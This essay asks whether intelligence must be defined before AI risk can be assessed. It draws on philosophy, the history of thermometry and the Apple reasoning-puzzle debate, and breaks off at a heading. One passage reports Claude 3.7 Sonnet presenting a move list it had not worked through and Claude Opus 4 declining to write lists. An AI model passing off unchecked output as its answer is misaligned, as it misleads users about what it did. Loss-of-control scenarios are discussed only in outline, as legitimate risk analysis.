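# Must intelligence be defined before AI risk can be assessed? Competence as the alternative

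## The dispute, and what each side claims

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often turn into debates about the word "intelligence". Someone warns that an advanced AI system could do great harm. A critic answers that the system is not really intelligent, or that the warning has no clear content because nobody has defined intelligence. The first speaker replies that the danger depends on what the system can do, which people can assess without defining intelligence. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this reply works, and about how much it proves if it does.

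Two computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell, debated the motion that the quest for true AI is a great existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Russell spoke for the motion and Mitchell against it on the Munk Debates podcast. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a post on the Alignment Forum, much of the debate was about the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell contended that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be an error to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down in advance what "good" means.

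According to the post, Russell used "intelligence" to mean a capacity to influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being friendly or helpful. If so, Mitchell could be right about the word and the machine would still have used up the universe's energy. But Mitchell may also have been predicting that any machine able to do so much would understand what people meant by their instructions, and a definition can't settle whether that is true.

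Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, make this reply in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website. They point out that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. They say they use "intelligence" to describe a machine's capabilities, not any inner process behind them. The fire comparison shows only that a thing can hurt people who cannot define it. Foresters still use a fair amount of theory to forecast where a fire will spread.

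Other critics require consciousness rather than the common sense Mitchell asked for. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious machine could have no real malice. Bill Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that the danger comes from the machine's behaviour.

### What an AI risk assessment covers

A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and what might prevent it. Whether to release an AI system, hold it back, or release it with restrictions usually depends on this assessment.

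The harms fall roughly into misuse, accident and loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, for instance to find the weak point in a hospital's network. The system may be working as its makers intended. In an accident, nobody wants the harm, which comes from a badly specified objective, a situation unlike anything in the system's training, or a careless organisation. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

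Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, classify the risks slightly differently, treating competitive deployment, where rivalry pushes developers to put unsafe systems into use, as a separate cause. They also distinguish three extreme outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They say that none of these requires a conscious or hostile machine, and that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who is using it and what safeguards surround it.

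The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others. Testers can already check whether a model helps an attacker break into a network, but nobody can run that kind of check on human extinction. Researchers quote a "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will end in existential catastrophe, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such figures as resting on theoretical argument and expert judgement, with no standard method for reaching them. The word "intelligence" is also hardest to avoid when discussing existential catastrophe, because much of the theory uses it.

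### Rival definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that there were already more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago. Many recent ones define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, but they differ in what they count as AGI.

- Some count test performance. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, which they break into ten domains taken from the psychology of human ability testing. OpenAI's charter sits nearby but counts work instead of test scores: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
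- Some count learning efficiency. For the AI researcher François Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, so skill that comes from enormous practice earns little credit.
- Some count success at achieving goals. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in a 1976 passage reproduced in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, measured intelligence by the ability to reach stated ends despite the difficulties of the environment, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later put a similar idea into a formula.
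- Some require human-like understanding: a grasp of meaning, or thinking that works in something like the way human thinking works. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) contrasts this "human-like" intelligence with "human-level" intelligence, which is only a matter of doing as well as people do.

The same machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of measurement and evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed on Chollet's measure and on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, where the systems severely lacked long-term memory storage. The result under the economic definition was undetermined without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera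 Briones did all the scoring alone and AI has advanced since, so the individual results matter less than the disagreement among them. That disagreement could narrow, because a machine that was good at everything would satisfy every definition that measures attainment, leaving only the demand for human-like understanding in dispute.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to forecasters defining it differently.

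Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that people define intelligence differently because their values differ. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes and evaluates it. OpenAI's definition, for example, reflects the judgment that paid work is the kind worth counting, and a definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental ability above bodily skill. If conflicting values are the cause of the disagreement, more data about machines will not resolve it, and anyone who waits for an agreed definition before assessing risk may never assess it.

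Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the best standard for measuring progress in AI would also be the best for assessing risk, because a risk standard requires first judging which risks matter most. This is a problem for the other side too, since a team that measures separate abilities instead of "intelligence" still has to choose which abilities to measure.

Researchers have taken both approaches. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that a single definition is urgently needed, partly to support better decisions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a working list of cognitive abilities to test, without attempting a definitive account of cognition.

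### Chen and colleagues against Feser

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment article, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, answered yes. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and required breadth across domains and strong performance within them. According to Erika Johnson, who covered the article for the University of California, they think people are wrong to also demand perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like architecture, and superintelligence, which means far exceeding human performance in virtually all domains.

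They sorted their evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading language models of the time had reached the first two. They conceded that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but held that people can recognise clear cases without one.

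The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) replied on 7 February in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objecting to the definition on three grounds. He argues that it is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are, in one common usage, simply the tasks that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because it covers mimicry as well as intelligence, just as "a yellowish metal" covers pyrite as well as gold. Finally, he says it describes the products of intelligence, such as mathematics and science, rather than intelligence itself, which is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, computers process symbols without grasping their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, much as a stage magician simulates magic.

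The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer. Chen and colleagues could drop the word "cognitive" and list the tasks, and they partly do so already by naming mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. The complaint about mimicry is harder to answer, and Feser is not the only one to make it. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without any intelligence. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of human-centred bias when they ask about tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, disputes details of the argument, but its bigger objection is to the question itself.

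Who is right matters little for assessing risk. Feser allows that more data or better algorithms might remove the mistakes that reveal the machines' lack of intelligence, but says this would only yield "a more convincing simulation". Even so, if a simulated chemist's recipes work, following them still produces real chemicals. A reader commenting under the post similarly argues that a computer able to develop the means to wipe out humanity would have massive consequences whether or not it was "really" intelligent. Feser could respond that a simulation must always fail at something important, but he names no task in the post that a machine could never do.

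Even if Chen and colleagues are right, that would not settle the risk question either. They hold that autonomy is not part of intelligence, but they also think the growing autonomy of AI systems makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. They could therefore judge a system intelligent without knowing how autonomous it is, which they consider important for safety.

### Three positions

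The definition-first view is that nobody can properly assess AI risk until someone defines intelligence, reasoning or understanding. The computer scientist Michael Littman came close to this view in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*. Littman was happy for people to raise awareness, but he compared proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy file this under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", which is a bit unfair to Littman, whose complaint was that safety work needs a context. His argument was also stronger in 2015, when there were no general-purpose AI systems to test.

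The investment firm Pebblebed takes a harder line in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. It argues that no theorem is about intelligence, so nobody should take extreme measures such as halting AI research without a formal foundation as strict as computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve. This sets a standard for drastic policy but doesn't address what a company should do about a model it plans to release next month.

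The premise that definition must come first can also lead people to worry more about AI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper (abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society) that engineers cannot properly test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety, whereas they can test a system with a specific application. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they recommend building well-defined and well-scoped systems.

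*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives the view better support. It divides researchers into those who treat intelligence as one universal capacity and those who see many capacities with no common scale. The first group tends to put superintelligence first among the risks and look for general methods of control. The second worries more about biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation, and wants safeguards fitted to each setting. So assessors' ideas of intelligence can affect what they look for, even when they all have the same data. That is a good reason for assessors to state their idea of intelligence, but it doesn't show that assessment must wait until everyone shares one.

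A contract or regulation that takes effect when AGI arrives does need a definition of AGI before it can operate. Aguilera Briones insists on this, but does not require one for research on how systems behave and what risks they pose.

The weak competence claim is that people can assess AI risk by measuring competence, without a settled definition of intelligence. Competence here means a system's ability to produce a given kind of result reliably across a stated range of conditions; company policies and laws usually call it "capability". A tester can measure how often a model breaks into a certain kind of network without deciding whether the model understands networks. Testers still have to define the result they are measuring, such as what counts as breaking in.

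The strong competence claim is that measured competence is enough for a complete risk assessment. It implies the weak claim, but the weak claim does not imply it. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, think an AI can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, but they reject the simple inference that a more capable AI is more dangerous. If one copy of a model runs on a sealed computer and another controls a power grid, the two are equally competent but pose very different risks. This counts against the strong claim but not the weak one, because assessing the difference requires knowing what each copy has access to, not defining intelligence.

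People still confuse the two claims. Someone who has shown that risk can be assessed without defining intelligence may then wrongly treat a high test score as proof of danger. A critic who sees that the score doesn't prove danger may conclude, also wrongly, that the assessment needed the definition.

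## Whether a thing must be defined before it can be judged

The definition-first view goes back at least to Plato. In several of his dialogues, Socrates asks someone who talks confidently about courage or virtue to say what it is. When they can't, Socrates concludes that neither of them knows the things they had been saying about it. In the *Meno* he says that he can't know whether virtue is teachable when he doesn't know what virtue is, just as someone who didn't know Meno at all couldn't know whether he was handsome or rich.

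### The priority of definition

According to the principle scholars call the priority of definition, one must know what F is to know anything about F. Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* divides this principle into two parts. According to (P), a person who doesn't know what F is can't know whether any particular thing is an instance of F. According to (D), that person can't know whether F has any important property. Someone who doesn't know what intelligence is therefore can't know, by (P), that a certain language model is intelligent or, by (D), that intelligence is dangerous.

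The philosopher Peter Geach attacked the principle in 1966 and named it the Socratic fallacy. He took Socrates to hold that nobody can know they are using a term correctly without a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in finding one. Geach answered, "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". People knew that water puts out fires long before any chemist knew what water was. Geach thought that people who roughly agree on which things a term applies to can look for a criterion that fits them, and that people who agree on a criterion can use it to check the examples. If examples couldn't be used to find a criterion, as he took Socrates to claim, people who didn't already have one could never get started.

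Geach also thought that when people agree on neither the examples nor a criterion, their discussion is futile, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing. The argument over machine intelligence is close to that. Everyone agrees that a physicist is intelligent and a brick isn't, but Chen and colleagues disagree with Feser about both what intelligence is and whether current language models have it. That is a good reason to ask a different question about the models.

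Commentators disagree about whether Socrates held the principle. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith think he required a definition only from someone who wants to judge cases in general, as an expert does, so an ordinary person could still know a few clear examples. Wolfsdorf rejects this reading. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reproaches himself for calling parts of some speeches beautiful when he can't say what beauty is, and nothing in the text suggests that the speeches were unusual. Whoever is right about Socrates, the principle is more plausible if it applies only to expert judgment. Even this version makes it hard to classify language models without a definition, because they aren't clear cases.

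Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, defends the principle that nobody can know that a thing is an example of F without a general account of F. Plato's word for knowledge is *episteme*, and he thought that anyone who claims it must give an explanation. In that sense of "know", the principle is unsurprising. People can still have true beliefs about examples and use them to search for the account. Prior therefore thinks that the principle is harmless, and that Geach went wrong by reading "know" in its everyday sense.

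The two senses give different results for AI. In the everyday sense, a tester who watches a model break into a network knows that it broke in, and no future theory of intelligence will change that. In Prior's sense, the tester still lacks an explanation of why the model succeeded, which would help predict whether it would succeed against a different kind of network. Plato says in the *Meno* that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa arrives just as surely as one who knows the way, but that people tend to lose correct opinions they cannot explain. Test results without a theory have a similar weakness, because they may not hold outside the conditions of the test.

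This is a real drawback, but it doesn't make assessment impossible. Risk assessors mostly deal in probabilities and seldom claim to have the complete explanation that Plato wanted. Socrates himself stayed in prison and drank the hemlock without having a definition of justice. As Wolfsdorf points out, Socrates firmly believes in the *Crito* that it would be unjust to escape, but he doesn't claim to know it.

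The definition-first view also leads to a regress. If people must define a word before they can judge anything with it, they must first define the words in the definition, and so on. Wolfsdorf avoids this by limiting the principle to virtue and its parts, which were what Socrates cared about. Someone who applies it to AI needs a similar limit, and a reason why "intelligence" needs a definition first but "network" and "password" don't. The obvious reason is that people disagree much more about what intelligence is. But then an assessor can avoid most of the trouble by describing the danger in words whose meanings people agree on.

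### How people measured temperature before they could define it

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature before they could define it. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but they could not check this without a thermometer they already trusted.

People first judged temperature by touch, which puts things in a rough order from cold to hot. Then came thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or liquid rose and fell but which had no numerical scale. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, and then began to use them to correct touch. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope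 gives a single reading.

To put numbers on thermometers, instrument makers needed fixed points, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils. But the boiling point turned out to vary with air pressure and even with the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without any theory of heat, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

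An adequate theory came only after this. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848, based on the theory of heat engines, and revised it over the following years. Physicists could then use the theory to correct the air thermometers that had helped them reach it. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, and may then use the better one to find errors in the first.

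The history of thermometry shows that a quantity can sometimes be measured before it is defined. It gives weaker support for measuring intelligence on a single scale, because thermometry had advantages that intelligence testing may lack.

Thermometers filled with air, alcohol and mercury differed in the size of a degree, but they nearly always showed the same bath to be the hotter of two. Intelligence tests don't reliably produce even a consistent ranking. Whether a language model outperforms a well-educated adult depends on the test, as Aguilera Briones found when the same systems passed one standard and failed others.

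Thermometers also had fixed points that any laboratory could reproduce. Measuring a bath's temperature once doesn't raise the next reading, whereas an AI benchmark can become useless once its answers get into the training data. Temperature readings also predict which way heat will flow when two bodies touch. It is less clear what a score for general intelligence predicts. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

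The weak competence claim doesn't depend on solving these problems, since it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Chang's history suggests that people who test separate abilities should start with the measures they have and expect to revise them. It doesn't guarantee that those measures will all turn out to measure the same thing.

### Verbal disputes and how to detect them

Some arguments about intelligence may need no measurement, because the two sides already agree on the facts. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes his main example from William James. A man walks around a tree, while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James settles the dispute over whether the man goes round the squirrel by separating two meanings of "go round". The man does go round it if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not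 if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it.

For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal when people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what some word in it means. It can be hard to tell when this is so, because few people can say exactly what they mean by their words. He therefore proposes a test that requires no definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

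1. Bar the disputed word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree about the new sentence, reasonable people would also come to agree about the old one.
3. Judge by what is left. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and the two sides can now argue about that sentence. If there isn't one, the dispute was probably verbal.

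People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer could stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is about more than a word. If people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stopped using the word "planet", it would be hard to find anything they still disagreed about, except how astronomers should use words.

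When people argue over a question of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends giving each side's meaning its own numbered term. Intelligence-1 could be success at reaching goals across many environments, and intelligence-2 could be Chollet's efficiency at learning new skills. People can then ask which of the two a given machine has and what follows from that. Chalmers thinks that once they have settled this, little depends on which one is "really" intelligence. He would start instead from the role a concept has to play. A risk assessor wants a concept that helps predict harm, and the best one for that purpose may differ from the one a psychologist or a philosopher of mind would choose.

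The method has an exception that Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. In a language whose only moral word was "good", barring that word would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, even though the disagreements would be real. He thinks this happens rarely in English, and only with very basic concepts.

### "Language models do not reason"

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published a paper that many people took as proof that language models can't reason. The argument that followed is well suited to Chalmers's method, because both sides ran experiments and often agreed about the results.

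#### The experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles instead of standard mathematics tests, partly because a model may have seen the answers to a published test during training, and partly because they could make a puzzle harder one step at a time without changing its rules. There were four:

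- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
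- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied with the model, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Models given the correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping only had to carry out the steps, but they still failed at about the same size.

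Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing for models to learn from. They conclude that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

#### The replies

The most damaging reply came from Lawsen (2025), who pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had given the models these impossible puzzles and marked them as failing.

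Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, also blamed limits on output length. Listing the moves takes about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for no more than 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. But Lawsen conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and suggested that they chose to stop early.

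*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post from the same month, has some evidence for this. It describes a repeat of part of the experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given nine or more disks, would write that the full list was too long to work out by hand. The model would then give the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves that it hadn't worked through. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to write the list at all.

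Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics in a revised version that dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept the original conclusion. The models usually made their first wrong move long before they reached their output limit, at around move 40 of 255 in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Most of the models had also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which is solvable. For the larger puzzles, the early mistakes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that stops working through the puzzle and writes a careless list of moves will also go wrong early.

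Other researchers tested the output-limit explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models had 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi and never ran out. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that Apple hadn't tested, for only a few moves at a time from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When they had two copies of the model work together through dialogue, the copies struggled from four disks on and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. The length of the answer was therefore only part of the problem.

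The results for River Crossing were different. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, an 11-move puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests because a boat for four makes the crossing much simpler, which is also why Apple left those cases out.

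#### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further, completing a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They used fairly small, non-reasoning models. Each model call handled one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting.

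The arithmetic shows why this works. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves. Suppose instead that the system waits until one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is correct 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of four votes to be chosen, the system makes a mistake about once in 100 million moves and would complete the 20-disk puzzle about 99% of the time. This assumes that the model's errors are independent. If the model reliably made the same mistake in the same position, voting would not correct it.

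People decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, so the experiment tested how well the models could carry out a plan but not whether they could find one. Meyerson and colleagues leave it to philosophers to say whether the earlier failures show that models don't reason.

#### Steady noise instead of collapse

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) study mistakes on long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, reversing a list and Tower of Hanoi. They propose that the attention mechanism, by which a model picks out the relevant parts of the text so far, is always slightly off. The small errors add up over the task, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. On this account, the mistakes don't involve a breakdown in reasoning.

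The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and a number q that counts roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q is 2 the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is about 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. On a graph this looks very much like a collapse, although the noise rate never changes.

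Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. It fitted most of them well, with some systematic deviations, but in one case it failed completely until they changed the problem. A simpler theory, in which every output token has the same independent chance of being wrong, didn't fit well.

#### What is left without the word "reason"

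Chalmers's first step is to bar the words "reason", "think" and "understand". Much of the argument between Apple and its critics then disappears. Both sides agree that the models of early 2025 would usually fail if they had to write out all 1,023 moves for ten disks. They also agree that a program can solve the puzzle easily, and Apple accepts that standard programs for it are probably in the models' training data. Apple's researchers use "reasoning" to mean working through the steps correctly without outside help, while their critics use it to mean finding a way to get the answer, which can include writing a program. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* says that its author would almost certainly make a mistake in writing out 1,023 moves, and would write a script instead.

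Several disagreements survive the second step, and all of them are predictions.

If models hit a barrier on longer problems, their accuracy should drop at some point in a way that better error correction can't fix. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, accuracy should follow their curve, and a model with less noise should show the same curve stretched over longer tasks. Meyerson and colleagues' result counts against a fixed barrier for tasks that people can divide into small steps whose answers a vote can settle. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows the steps in advance.

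The two explanations also predict different results on new problems. If models depend on having seen similar examples, as Apple's researchers suspect, they should do badly on an invented puzzle even when it is short. If models struggle because few sequences of moves work, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results suggest, an invented puzzle with many solutions should be easy. Someone could test this with a puzzle that has never been on the web.

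People also disagree about whether failing at puzzles predicts failure at anything else. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps in order could write complex code. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* replies that failing to execute thousands of steps by hand is very different from failing to generalise. Lawsen's 15-disk programs support this reply only slightly, because Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise. Settling the question would require testing the same models on coding and puzzles to see whether those that do better at one also do better at the other. Shojaee and colleagues themselves describe their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

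Finally, the limits may not last. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so a failure at eight disks is poor evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

So the dispute was partly about the meaning of words, but the rest of it matters for assessing risk. To judge whether a model could carry out a long attack on a computer network, an assessor needs to know how its error rate grows with the number of steps, whether it can notice and repair its mistakes, whether it can cope with a system unlike any in its training data, and what tools it has. Apple kept tools out of the experiments to study the model alone, which is reasonable for that purpose, but an attacker would have no reason to do the same.

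Someone could accept every one of these predictions and still insist that the models don't really reason. Shojaee and colleagues come close to this when they defend the ban on tools by citing Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. If the claim is that the models lack conscious understanding, the disagreement may be real and of the kind Chalmers's exception covers, because consciousness is hard to explain in other words. It could matter a great deal for how people should treat the models, but two people who disagree only about this expect the same attacks on the same networks.

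### When the word itself matters

Chalmers doesn't think people can always set words aside. Whether an act counts as murder or torture may depend on what the word means, but a court's answer can still send someone to prison. Words also influence people who never look at the details. Newspapers covered Apple's paper widely, and a reader who takes "cannot reason" to mean "cannot do much" may worry less about AI than the evidence warrants.

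Contracts are another of his examples, and the best-known contract of this kind in AI was between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Their original arrangement gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. A great deal of money therefore depended on a term with no agreed definition. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed to treat AGI as reached when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Few people who study the mind would accept that as a definition of intelligence, but accountants could check whether it had been met.

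The companies later gave the decision to an expert panel. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had arrived. The terms also set thresholds for computing power that would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it. People can measure computing power without agreeing about intelligence. Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 in which the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

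The clause lasted two more months. Under new terms announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took those words to mean that the AGI clause had ended. The companies did something like Chalmers's first step in their own contract, replacing the disputed word with dates and a cap on payments.

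Lawmakers can't always do without a definition. A law that places duties on the developers of dangerous AI has to state which systems it covers, and even one that refers to capabilities instead of intelligence needs a threshold that a court can apply.

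## What competence is, and how it differs from understanding

To test whether a system is competent at something, people have to specify four things: the kind of result, the range of conditions, the success rate that counts as reliable, and the resources the system may use, such as time, tools and repeated attempts. Changing any one of these can make the same system go from competent to incompetent.

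### A worked example

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that at least one leading model got wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. The table shows what testers would conclude, under different standards, about a model that answers this question six times and gets it right five times. The figures are invented, and a real test would need far more than six answers.

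| What the testers require | Successes | Competent? |
|---|---|---|
| The right number, for this picture, at least 80% of the time, with time to reason first | 5 of 6 (83%) | Yes |
| A different result: pointing to the right mugs | 3 of 6 (50%) | No |
| Wider conditions: this picture and three similar ones | 14 of 24 (58%) | No |
| A higher success rate: at least 95% | 5 of 6 (83%) | No |
| Fewer resources: no reasoning before the answer | 2 of 6 (33%) | No |

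These verdicts don't contradict each other, because each is about a different competence.

Kelly and colleagues measured how much the required success rate matters. They wrote each question in four closely related versions, which made 544 questions in all, and had 18 models answer every question six times without tools. They then calculated what would happen if someone drew four of the six answers at random. For a model with five right answers out of six, at least one of the four is certain to be right, since there is only one wrong answer to draw. The chance that all four are right is the number of ways to choose four of the five right answers, divided by the number of ways to choose four of all six:

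C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3.

If the model did equally well on all four versions of the question, the chance that all sixteen answers were right would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but by the sixteen-answer standard they averaged only 85.8%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%. People scored 90.8% on a single try at the original questions, lower than the best models. Each person answered only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so their results probably make models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general.

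How reliably a model must succeed to count as competent depends on the danger being assessed. A hospital that relies on a model to read prescriptions needs it to be right every time. Someone using a model to break into the hospital's network may need only one success in a hundred attempts, provided nobody notices the failures.

Other researchers define capability similarly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of success on a fixed computing budget is above some threshold, which rules out lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, and treats a single failed item as one observation that isn't enough for a diagnosis.

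### Competence and performance

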